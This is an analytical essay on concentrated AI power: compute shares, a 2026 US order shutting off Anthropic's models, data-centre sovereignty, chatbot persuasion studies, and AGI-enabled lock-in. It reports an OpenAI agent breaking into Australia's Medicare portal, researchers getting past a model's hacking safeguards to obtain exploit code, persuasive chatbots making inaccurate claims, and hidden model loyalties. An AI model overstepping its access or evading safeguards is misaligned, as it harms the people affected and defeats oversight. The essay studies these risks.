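The United States and China together control roughly 90% of AI computing infrastructure, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). An earlier count, which covered only a minority of AI supercomputers, found about three quarters of the counted capacity in the United States and 15% in China. The two countries also account for nearly all the compute that developers have used to train frontier models, according to *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* (Poleg). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models, and Chinese companies make the best open-weight ones. Europe's nearest equivalent is France's Mistral, whose models lag behind.

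These shares are larger than any country's share of manufacturing in the industrial era, even the 45% that the United States had in 1953. But American control of AI compute depends on other countries, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips with Dutch machines.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. It put Fable on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking, and provided Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners that defend software.

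At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring foreign nationals from both models unless the company got a licence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

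The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

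Anthropic said that the report had revealed nothing especially dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the company's own tests, several less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

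The order's legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who sends a model a question never receives the model itself. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July the head of the export-control bureau told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

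The government backed down in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique in Amazon's report. It also promised the government early access to future models, and staff and compute to help test them.

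This is strong evidence that the US government can cut off foreign users, including allies, from the best American AI overnight, but much weaker evidence of how much harm that would do. The models were three days old, so hardly any hospital or ministry could have come to rely on them, and rival models were still available. The loss probably mattered most in cybersecurity. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing access had stunted US allies' cyber capabilities.

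### Rented capacity in Abu Dhabi

A country might try to protect itself by hosting data centres on its own soil, as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is doing. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would help operate it. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the compute is "reserved for US hyperscalers [the largest cloud companies] and approved cloud service providers".

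OpenAI's part of the campus, Stargate UAE, is planned to reach one gigawatt. G42 pays for it, and OpenAI and Oracle run it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that in December 2026 builders finished the campus's first two buildings, which will provide 200 megawatts once commissioned.

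Abu Dhabi's government has also begun to use OpenAI's models to help officials check permit applications against the rules, starting with food imports. Under a deal signed in November, Mubadala, the emirate's investment fund, will use AI to find investments and assess their risks. The permit checks run on chips inside the country, and officials make the final decisions, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026).

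The Emirates therefore has the land, the buildings and the electricity, but an American company has the model. If Washington ordered OpenAI to stop serving foreigners, the company would have to obey wherever the chips were. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) draws the same conclusion about data centres in France. Hosting them might give France some leverage over Washington but would not prevent a shut-off.

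That leverage could be considerable. The Emirates could cut off the power to American companies' machines, or seize the chips and run open-weight models on them. But they could probably do this only once, because nobody in America would sell them chips again.

A large data centre is also a target. In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and a month later Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate as a target. The Emirates is now drawing up plans to replace the single campus with a network of smaller sites, some underground, according to a Reuters report summarised in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan.

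### The German cables

Britain once held a similar position in telegraphy. In the early 1890s British companies owned about two thirds of the world's submarine cables, and other countries used them to govern their colonies. In 1899, during the Boer War, Britain censored the cables to southern and eastern Africa and banned coded messages. France and Germany objected and began to lay more cables of their own, and by 1904 Germany had two to New York.

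Early on 5 August 1914, hours after Britain declared war, a British ship pulled up Germany's telegraph cables in the English Channel and cut them. Germany owned the cables, but Britain controlled the waters they ran through. Similarly, a country could own its data centres and still depend on somebody else for the model or replacement chips.

Germany could still use radio and other countries' cables, but British intelligence could read much of what it sent. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States. It travelled partly over an American diplomatic line through London. The British decoded it and showed it to the Americans, who entered the war in April. Britain gained more from reading the message than it would have from blocking it, and a company that runs another government's AI might likewise learn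 more by leaving it on than by shutting it off.

Much of the June episode therefore has precedents. Britain interfered with neutral countries' messages in 1899 much as Washington interfered with its allies' AI in 2026. One difference is that AI can help make decisions, while the cables carried decisions that people in Berlin had already made.

### When the supplier provides judgment and labour

The German government still had all its officials after it lost its cables, but a government that had replaced officials with foreign AI would lose part of its workforce if that AI were shut off. Suppose a tax office whose 1,000 clerks handle 10,000 returns a day keeps 100 clerks and gives 9,000 of the daily returns to a foreign model. An 18-day shut-off would leave 162,000 returns undone, and the remaining clerks would need 162 days to clear them, even if no new ones arrived. The availability of a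 substitute matters more than who owns the first model, because an office that could switch to another model within two days would have a backlog of only 18,000 returns.

This dependence would grow with time. A year after automating, the office could probably rehire many of its former clerks. After twenty years most of them would have retired, and nobody would have trained replacements.

An AI developer could also influence a government without cutting off its access, by shaping the advice its models give. A cable company could read or delay a minister's telegrams, but it couldn't write convincing replies. Abu Dhabi's permit checks offer some protection, because officials can trace each assessment back to a written rule. An investment fund like Mubadala has no such rule for judging whether a company is worth buying, so it would find a slight bias towards American companies much harder to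 detect. There is no evidence that OpenAI's models have such a bias, but a buyer would struggle to rule it out.

A country that relies on foreign AI can often replace it more easily than countries could once replace foreign cables. Laying an ocean cable took a fleet and a great deal of money, whereas an AI customer can often switch to a rival's model or download an open-weight one. How much this helps depends on how far the alternatives lag behind the model being replaced. In June 2026 they were close enough that most users could manage with them. During an intelligence explosion, a model only a few months old might be too far behind to serve as a substitute.

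### Can a company outgrow its own government?

A company could also become too powerful for its own government to restrain. In *The Technopolar Moment* (2021), the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that the biggest technology companies had begun to rival states, because they made the rules in a digital world that governments hardly controlled. He pointed to Facebook and Twitter, which suspended a sitting American president's accounts after the Capitol riot in January 2021. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service towards Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

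Governments have nonetheless won several direct confrontations with companies. China stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares in 2020 and fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion the next year. Anthropic thought the June order was a mistake, but turned off its best products the same day. Reuters reports that earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist.

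The military dispute partly supports Bremmer, because a company said no to the world's strongest army and stayed in business. But the army could turn to other developers. If one company's AI were far ahead of the rest, as in Cotra's scenario, the army would have to accept that company's terms or try to take the company over.

AI companies also depend on one another. Anthropic rents computing capacity from Amazon, whose researchers wrote the report that led to the shut-off. Marciniak (2026) warns in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that the same company can be a developer's supplier, investor and competitor. Amazon is all three to Anthropic. These ties make it harder for a developer to escape control, though a cloud company, rather than the public, holds some of that control.

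Governments have been less forceful in making general rules. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that outside auditors will report to each company's board and not to any public authority. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body. Görgen concludes that the companies have gained authority over their own models. That seems right about routine supervision, but the June order suggests that Washington can still overrule them when it wants to.

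Smaller countries have fewer ways to control foreign AI companies. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, according to Görgen. Australia could prosecute or fine the company, but it couldn't shut down data centres in Texas. Bremmer's thesis therefore fits Australia better than the United States or China. His 2025 essay *The Technopolar Paradox* put more emphasis on the merging of corporate and state power in the United States. For a dependent country, it may make little difference whether the company or its government makes the decisions.

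The American government's control over its companies could also weaken. Washington could shut off Fable without much disruption because the government had managed without the model until that week. Even so, it restored Mythos to American institutions within two weeks. If the country's tax office and air defences had relied on one company's model for years, shutting it off would have hurt the government at least as much as the company. Parliament could take over the East India Company partly because the Company didn't run Britain.

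### What smaller powers are doing

Nolan reports that the European Union relies on foreign suppliers for more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing. Nine days before the June order, the European Commission proposed tripling data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The proposal is part of a package that aims for €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over a decade. The Commission has not yet confirmed who will pay.

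The $490 billion over ten years is $49 billion a year, about 5% of the world's capital spending on AI, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion a year. Tripling capacity in five to seven years means growing 17% to 25% a year, which would raise Europe's share only if the rest of the world grew more slowly.

The Commission also wants to grade cloud and AI services on four levels of sovereignty, so that no supplier has a "kill switch" over sensitive public work, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. But only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. Companies also have their own reasons to keep buying from American suppliers. The French defence company Thales signed a partnership with Google Cloud in May, as Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports.

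Countries could also pool their compute. Euronews (2026) suggests a coalition of Europe, Britain, Canada and Japan. Everyone outside the United States and China controls only about 10% of AI compute, but that might be enough to build a frontier model. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, and if the five largest developers together use less than half of it, they average less than a tenth each. However, the coalition would have to devote nearly all its chips to a single project and agree on who could use the result. It would also need researchers, and the French AI and Digital Council suggests recruiting foreign staff at American companies whom the restrictions had affected.

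Open-weight models are the cheapest protection, because nobody else can switch off a model that a government has downloaded and runs on its own machines. The government could still fall behind if the developer stopped releasing new versions. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, it might also worry about hidden loyalties, though these would be easier to look for in a downloaded model than in a rented one. Marciniak notes that open-weight models lower the barriers to entry but leave their users dependent on advanced chips and, often, on large cloud providers.

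| Arrangement | What foreigners could still withdraw | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign model in a foreign data centre | The whole service | Other suppliers, if any are willing |
| Foreign model in a domestic data centre, as in Abu Dhabi | The model, updates and new chips | Buildings, power and perhaps the installed chips |
| Open-weight model on domestic machines | Future versions and new chips | The downloaded model |
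| Domestic model on domestic machines | New chips | The model and the ability to improve it |

Every arrangement in the table leaves a country dependent on imported chips, but losing the supply of chips would do less immediate harm than losing access to a model. Installed chips keep working for years, which gives a government time to negotiate or find another supplier.

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford quoted by Nolan, questions whether Europe needs to match American systems and suggests smaller models that need less electricity. That is probably good advice for permits and tax returns. It is riskier for defence, where a country may face the best model an opponent can get.

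## What would such power mean for individual autonomy?

A fully sovereign government can still leave its citizens little freedom. Individual autonomy is a person's ability to form their own judgments and act on them. Other people can reduce it by using force, controlling a person's options, or influencing their beliefs.

Prisoners can't act freely but can keep their own opinions, as many Soviet dissidents did. A state can also limit people's options without imprisoning them, which takes fewer guards. Stalin's internal passport system kept most collective farmers out of the cities, and red health codes restricted the movements of angry bank customers in Henan. People usually know when an official has refused them a permit, but they may not know when somebody has shaped their beliefs, because they would have to use those same beliefs to find out.

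*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) divides power into five kinds: physical, economic, authoritative, epistemic and narrative. Physical power roughly matches force, economic and authoritative power match control over options, and epistemic and narrative power match influence over beliefs.

How much AGI would increase the power to control people by force depends on whether the machines obey and how often surveillance picks out the wrong people. There is more direct evidence about people's options and beliefs, because existing AI already affects both.

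### What propaganda could do

The Nazis controlled German radio from 1933 and promoted a cheap receiver so that more people would listen. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with better and worse reception. Before Hitler took office, radio carried pro-government news and slowed the growth of the Nazi vote. Afterwards, it helped the party win votes and recruit members. Anti-Semitic broadcasts led more people to denounce Jews in places with a history of anti-Semitism, but had the opposite effect in places without one.

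Propaganda in democracies has usually had weaker effects. In *The People's Choice* (1944), Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues repeatedly interviewed about 600 voters in an Ohio county during the 1940 presidential campaign, and only about 8% switched from one candidate to the other. Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments on American campaigning. Their best estimate was that advertising and canvassing had no effect on whom people chose in general elections.

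People may be easier to persuade than these results suggest. American candidates campaign against each other, so their efforts may cancel out, whereas the Nazis had silenced their opponents and controlled the schools. Voigtländer and Voth (2015) found that half a century later, Germans who had grown up under Nazi rule were still more anti-Semitic than older and younger Germans. Propaganda seems to have worked best when nobody could answer it, and on children and people who already partly agreed.

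It also had a technical weakness. A broadcast gave every listener the same message and couldn't respond to their objections.

### Steering behaviour through data

Shoshana Zuboff argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that technology companies have a different kind of power from totalitarian rulers, who used terror and wanted to remake what people believed. The companies collect data on what people do, predict what they will do next, and steer them towards whatever is profitable. Zuboff calls this "instrumentarian" power and thinks those who hold it don't care what people believe. For instance, businesses paid the makers of the game Pokémon Go to draw players to their premises, which didn't require the players to believe anything about the businesses.

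The writer Cory Doctorow objected in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff takes the companies' boasts to advertisers too seriously. He thinks the companies' power comes mostly from monopoly, which leaves people with few alternatives, and much less from any ability to control minds.

One of Zuboff's own examples partly supports Doctorow. In 2010 Facebook showed about 61 million American users a reminder to vote, usually with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Researchers estimated that this produced about 340,000 extra votes, or one for every 180 users, which is a tiny effect on each person. But the 2000 presidential election was decided by 537 votes in Florida, and a company that showed the reminder only to one party's supporters could decide an election that close.

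### Persuasion by chatbot

Chatbots can answer each person's objections, which a broadcast could not. In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* each published a large study of how well chatbots persuade people.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and afterwards. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

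The study also estimated what an AI would achieve if its developer combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions:

| | Average of all versions tested | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in agreement (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Shift among people who had disagreed (points) | 15.2 | 26.5 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

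Multiplying the last two rows gives about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and between six and seven in the most persuasive kind. The inaccurate claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, though. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. The number of claims affected persuasion much more, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong.

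People who change their minds in response to good evidence are exercising their own judgment, so they keep their autonomy. But hardly anyone can check 22 claims in nine minutes to find out whether the evidence is good.

Models that had information about a participant's views or background gained a surprisingly small 0.43 points on average, which further supports Doctorow. A company with years of someone's messages might do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

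*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, tested how chatbots affected people's choice between real candidates. More than 2,000 Americans took part before the 2024 election. In about six minutes, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the shifts were around 10 points. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained after more than a month. The chatbots were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

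A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments beat the AI's average. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

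The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the AI only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

However, a ruler wouldn't need AI that could beat champion debaters. Human canvassers would need 7.5 million hours to hold a nine-minute conversation with each of 50 million adults. That is a year of full-time work for about 3,750 people, some of whom might depart from the script. AI could talk to every citizen at once and argue nearly as well as a champion debater.

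### From the laboratory to the population

People outside an experiment can close the chat window, whereas participants in these studies had agreed to take part for money. In the *Nature* experiments, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political arguments with a chatbot.

A rough estimate of the effect on a whole population is

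average lasting shift = share of people reached × immediate shift × share of the shift that lasts.

The average shift was 9.4 points, and 40% of it lasted a month. At that rate, a campaign would move average opinion by about 0.2 points if it reached 5% of the public and by 3.8 points if it reached everyone. The points measure agreement, so they don't translate directly into votes. A rival campaign with similar AI would probably cancel out much of the effect.

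Concentrated power would change two of these conditions. If most people relied on one company's assistant for work, shopping and medical advice, the company could reach nearly everyone without asking them to discuss politics, and there might be no rival assistant to counter its bias. Nobody has measured the effects of talking daily for years with a single, slightly biased assistant. The effects might add up, or people might learn to discount the assistant's claims, as many Soviet readers learned to discount *Pravda*.

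The studies also suggest that persuasive AI may be hard to monopolise. Extra training made a small open-weight model, which could run on a laptop, as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. That helps smaller parties and dissidents, as well as scammers.

### Automated decisions

AI can limit people's options without persuading them of anything. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV warns that institutions may leave decisions about jobs, credit, public services and even reputations entirely to automated systems. He writes that these systems lack compassion, mercy and the hope that people can change, so they can exclude people in new ways.

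Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which began in 2015, shows how much harm a very simple system can do. Software spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Someone who had earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, and had correctly claimed benefits for the other half, appeared to have earned A$500 every fortnight. The government then demanded the benefits back unless the person could prove the software wrong. It unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people before it conceded the case in court in 2019.

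Robodebt supports Leo XIV's fear of exclusion, but it gives weaker support to the idea that mercy comes from human officials. Officials designed the scheme and kept it running for years despite complaints. Human bank managers also refused loans to whole neighbourhoods because of the residents' race. AGI could do considerably better than both, since it would have time to hear each person's story and could explain its decisions.

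When one system decides everything, people lose the chance to try elsewhere. A person whom one bank manager disliked could go to another bank. In Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring, firms that shared a model all rejected the same people. An applicant rejected by all of them would need someone with the authority to overrule the system, however fair or intelligent it was.

### Handing over judgment

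People also hand decisions to AI voluntarily. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, including about politics (Hackenburg et al., 2026).

Taking advice, such as a doctor's, doesn't by itself reduce a person's autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against them. It found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of one in ten thousand would mean 10,000 severe cases a day. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, so a company that trained its AI on user approval could make the problem worse. The researchers saw only the conversations, not what people did afterwards, and Anthropic was studying its own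 product.

Relying on AI may also weaken the skills people need to judge without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Within a few months, the doctors found growths in 22.4% of patients when working without AI, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the hospitals could explain some of the fall.

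*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Most people have never understood finance, but they could rely on experts who did and who disagreed with one another in public. The situation Harari fears would be new if no human expert could follow the arguments either.

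### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever cede decisions to superintelligent AI. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, had said in an October lecture that the industry had a "silent consensus" that AI would take over running society. People shared this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

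*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once AI drives more safely than people, insisting on human drivers causes avoidable deaths, and that the same could become true of medicine or disaster prevention. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though he had also said that people should stay in charge of many things even if they did them worse.

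Rival executives rejected ceding control of society to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept such a "handover". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to keep control over the future. On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control. They also argued that even perfectly aligned AI might be uncontrollable if it were far beyond human understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

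Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that letting AI govern was "a terrible idea", but he had mixed views on letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and that Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks.

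The executives' stated positions on government are nearly the same, but some critics doubt that these positions mean much. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks readers can fairly infer support for an AI handover from Amodei's writing and from other Anthropic leaders' plainer statements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, believes Amodei's denial but argues that none of the companies has a workable alternative. Mowshowitz thinks the only plan that avoids a handover and is better than one is not to build superintelligence.

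Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is sensible, but it may not hold for long. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination and so loses little autonomy. Setting a hospital's budget or deciding who gets parole can also look like a task, but it partly involves choosing which goals to pursue. A government could delegate such decisions one at a time, each for a good reason, until voters could no longer follow what it was doing, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Amodei's condition that AI stay subject to democratic processes would then offer little protection.

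It may matter little to the people affected whether the AI is following its own aims or those of the few people who control it, because in both cases someone else has chosen the goals.

### AI on the citizen's side

AI could also make people harder to manipulate. The economist Lionel Page (2026) argues in *AI and democracy* that AI spreads expert knowledge cheaply and fairly equally. It could help patients question doctors, customers avoid bad deals, and citizens compare a politician's promises with the evidence and with what the politician said last year. Politicians who expected such checks would have a reason to make fewer dubious claims.

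In 2016, Brazilian activists built Rosie, an early program for monitoring politicians. It searched the expense claims of members of parliament for suspicious payments and published what it found. Few citizens would have read thousands of receipts themselves.

Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 people, in which those who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true claims from false ones. They improved about as much as people who used an ordinary internet search, so the experiment is evidence that AI can inform voters, but not that it gives them a power they lacked. AI might add more when there is no time to search, for example by checking a persuasive chatbot's 22 claims as it makes them.

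Page's argument depends on each person's AI working for that person, with enough competition and openness to stop developers from slanting its advice. Citizens also need government records to check. Rosie depended on a parliament that published its members' expenses, and even a much more capable program could fail if the government kept its records secret.

Concentrated control of AI would undermine the condition about developers, since people would have to get their AI adviser from the organisation they most needed to question. Competition between companies would help, but less than it might seem, because different models often make the same mistakes. Citizens could also run open-weight models, which no company can alter once a user has downloaded them. An open-weight model several months behind the best would be good enough to audit a politician's expenses, but might not detect how a much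 more capable system was misleading its user.

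## Could such a concentration of power be checked or undone?

Citizens with good AI advisers might notice that somebody was gaining too much power, but they would still need a way to stop it. In the industrial era, something eventually checked such power. Parliament took over the East India Company, rivals outproduced Britain, a court split up Standard Oil, and Stalin died. Some writers think AGI could remove all such checks and make a concentration of power permanent.

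### How long autocracies last

Most modern autocracies have been fairly short-lived. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by its rules about who can lead and who influences policy, so one regime can have several leaders. Leaders held power for about seven years on average before being ousted, and regimes lasted about twice as long. Military regimes had roughly a 13% chance of falling in any given year, and monarchies about 2%.

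If a regime's yearly chance of falling is h, its chance of surviving t years is (1 − h)^t:

| Yearly chance of falling | Chance of lasting 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (military regimes) | 0.1% | about 1 in a million | practically zero |
| 2% (monarchies) | 36% | 13% | about 1 in 600 million |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

The formula is crude, because a regime that has survived for decades is probably safer than a new one. But it implies that for a regime to have even a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, AGI would have to make it twenty times less likely to fall each year than the monarchies were.

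The death of a dictator is a weaker check than one might expect. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, studied the 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* compares what followed with what happened when leaders left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits:

| | After a natural death | After other exits |
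|---|---|---|
| Regime still in place a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime still in place five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the leader left | 6% | 32% |

Part of the difference is to be expected, since people often stage revolts to end a regime. The dictators who died in office had also been unusually secure, with an average of 16 years in power. Still, the elites around a dead ruler usually have more to gain from agreeing on a successor than from fighting. Even among highly personal dictatorships, which lack a strong party or army to manage the succession, only 22% collapsed.

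A ruler's death can change how a regime governs without ending it, as Stalin's did. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2003) used leaders' deaths as a natural experiment, because the timing of those deaths has little to do with the economy. They found that growth tended to improve substantially after an autocrat died. Rulers' deaths have therefore done more to correct bad policies than to bring down regimes, and that correction would be lost if a ruler could keep governing through machines after death.

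Removing an autocratic regime doesn't necessarily disperse power. Geddes and colleagues found that more than half of the autocratic regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. Personal dictators also have good reason to hold on to power, since 69% of those who lost office faced exile, prison or death.

### The case for permanence

The economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian governments were bound to be short-lived or were just unlucky. In extracts from his chapter in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he points out that Hitler's regime lost a war within thirteen years, and that the Soviet Union and China both became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. To last, a totalitarian state needs successors who still believe in it. But while freer countries exist, it also has to expose its future leaders to foreign ideas, or it will fall behind.

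Caplan concluded that the most dangerous technologies would be those that helped solve the problem of succession, and the most dangerous political change a move towards world government. He gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand more (Econlib, 2008). He described this as a guess, and he was not thinking mainly of AI.

Lock-in is an arrangement of power that becomes practically impossible to reverse. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals almost perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursued those goals for millions of years or more.

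The mechanism has three parts. First, an AI system that understood its founders' aims could be stored and copied exactly, and could apply those aims to cases the founders never imagined. A constitution, by contrast, depends on later judges, who may read it differently. Second, other AI systems would enforce the decisions, so the institution wouldn't need loyal human successors. Third, the institution would need enough economic and military strength that no outsider could destroy it. It could reach that position by defeating its rivals, or the major powers could agree to create it.

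Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in is possible, not that it is likely, and they assume that developers can make AI reliably pursue a chosen goal. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case that this could be the most important century in history. *Stable totalitarianism* adds that no previous totalitarian state has come close to the dominance that lasting control would require.

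### Would the goals stay the same?

Random damage to stored data is the easiest problem to solve. Suppose a model takes up 10 trillion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a given year. A single copy would gain about 10 million wrong bits a year. If the keepers held three copies, compared them once a year and kept the majority value for each bit, about 30 wrong bits a year would get through. With five copies, about one wrong bit would get through every 10,000 years.

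Errors are harder to prevent when the system has to change. A regime would need new models to cope with new weapons, science or kinds of opposition. If each generation had a 99% chance of inheriting the original goals intact, those goals would have only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred generations. The regime could use stored copies of the first model to inspect each new one, and if this caught 99% of the faults, the goals' chance of surviving would rise to 99%.

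But the inspectors would probably share some of the new model's blind spots, since models tend to make the same mistakes. An old model, like a person, might also be unable to understand a far more capable successor. A regime could avoid these problems by never upgrading its AI, but that would be safe only if no rival kept improving its own.

### Would the rulers stay united?

Machines that carry out a dead ruler's wishes don't fully solve the problem of succession, because someone still has to decide whether anyone may change the instructions. If the ruler passes that authority on, the heirs can fight over it. If nobody inherits it, any mistake in the instructions becomes permanent, and a careful ruler might hesitate to risk that.

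Members of a small group would also have trouble trusting one another. Military regimes, in which officers share power and can constrain their leader, had the highest failure rate in Geddes and colleagues' data. AI might help by enforcing a bargain among the members, but each would have to be sure that nobody had given the AI a hidden loyalty, and the others would have the least trust in the member most skilled in AI.

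Splits among rulers are probably still the best hope of undoing a concentration of power from within, but they would not necessarily help anyone outside the ruling group. Losing factions in the industrial era often sought popular support, and they would have less reason to do so if machines did the fighting and the work.

### Would there be no rivals?

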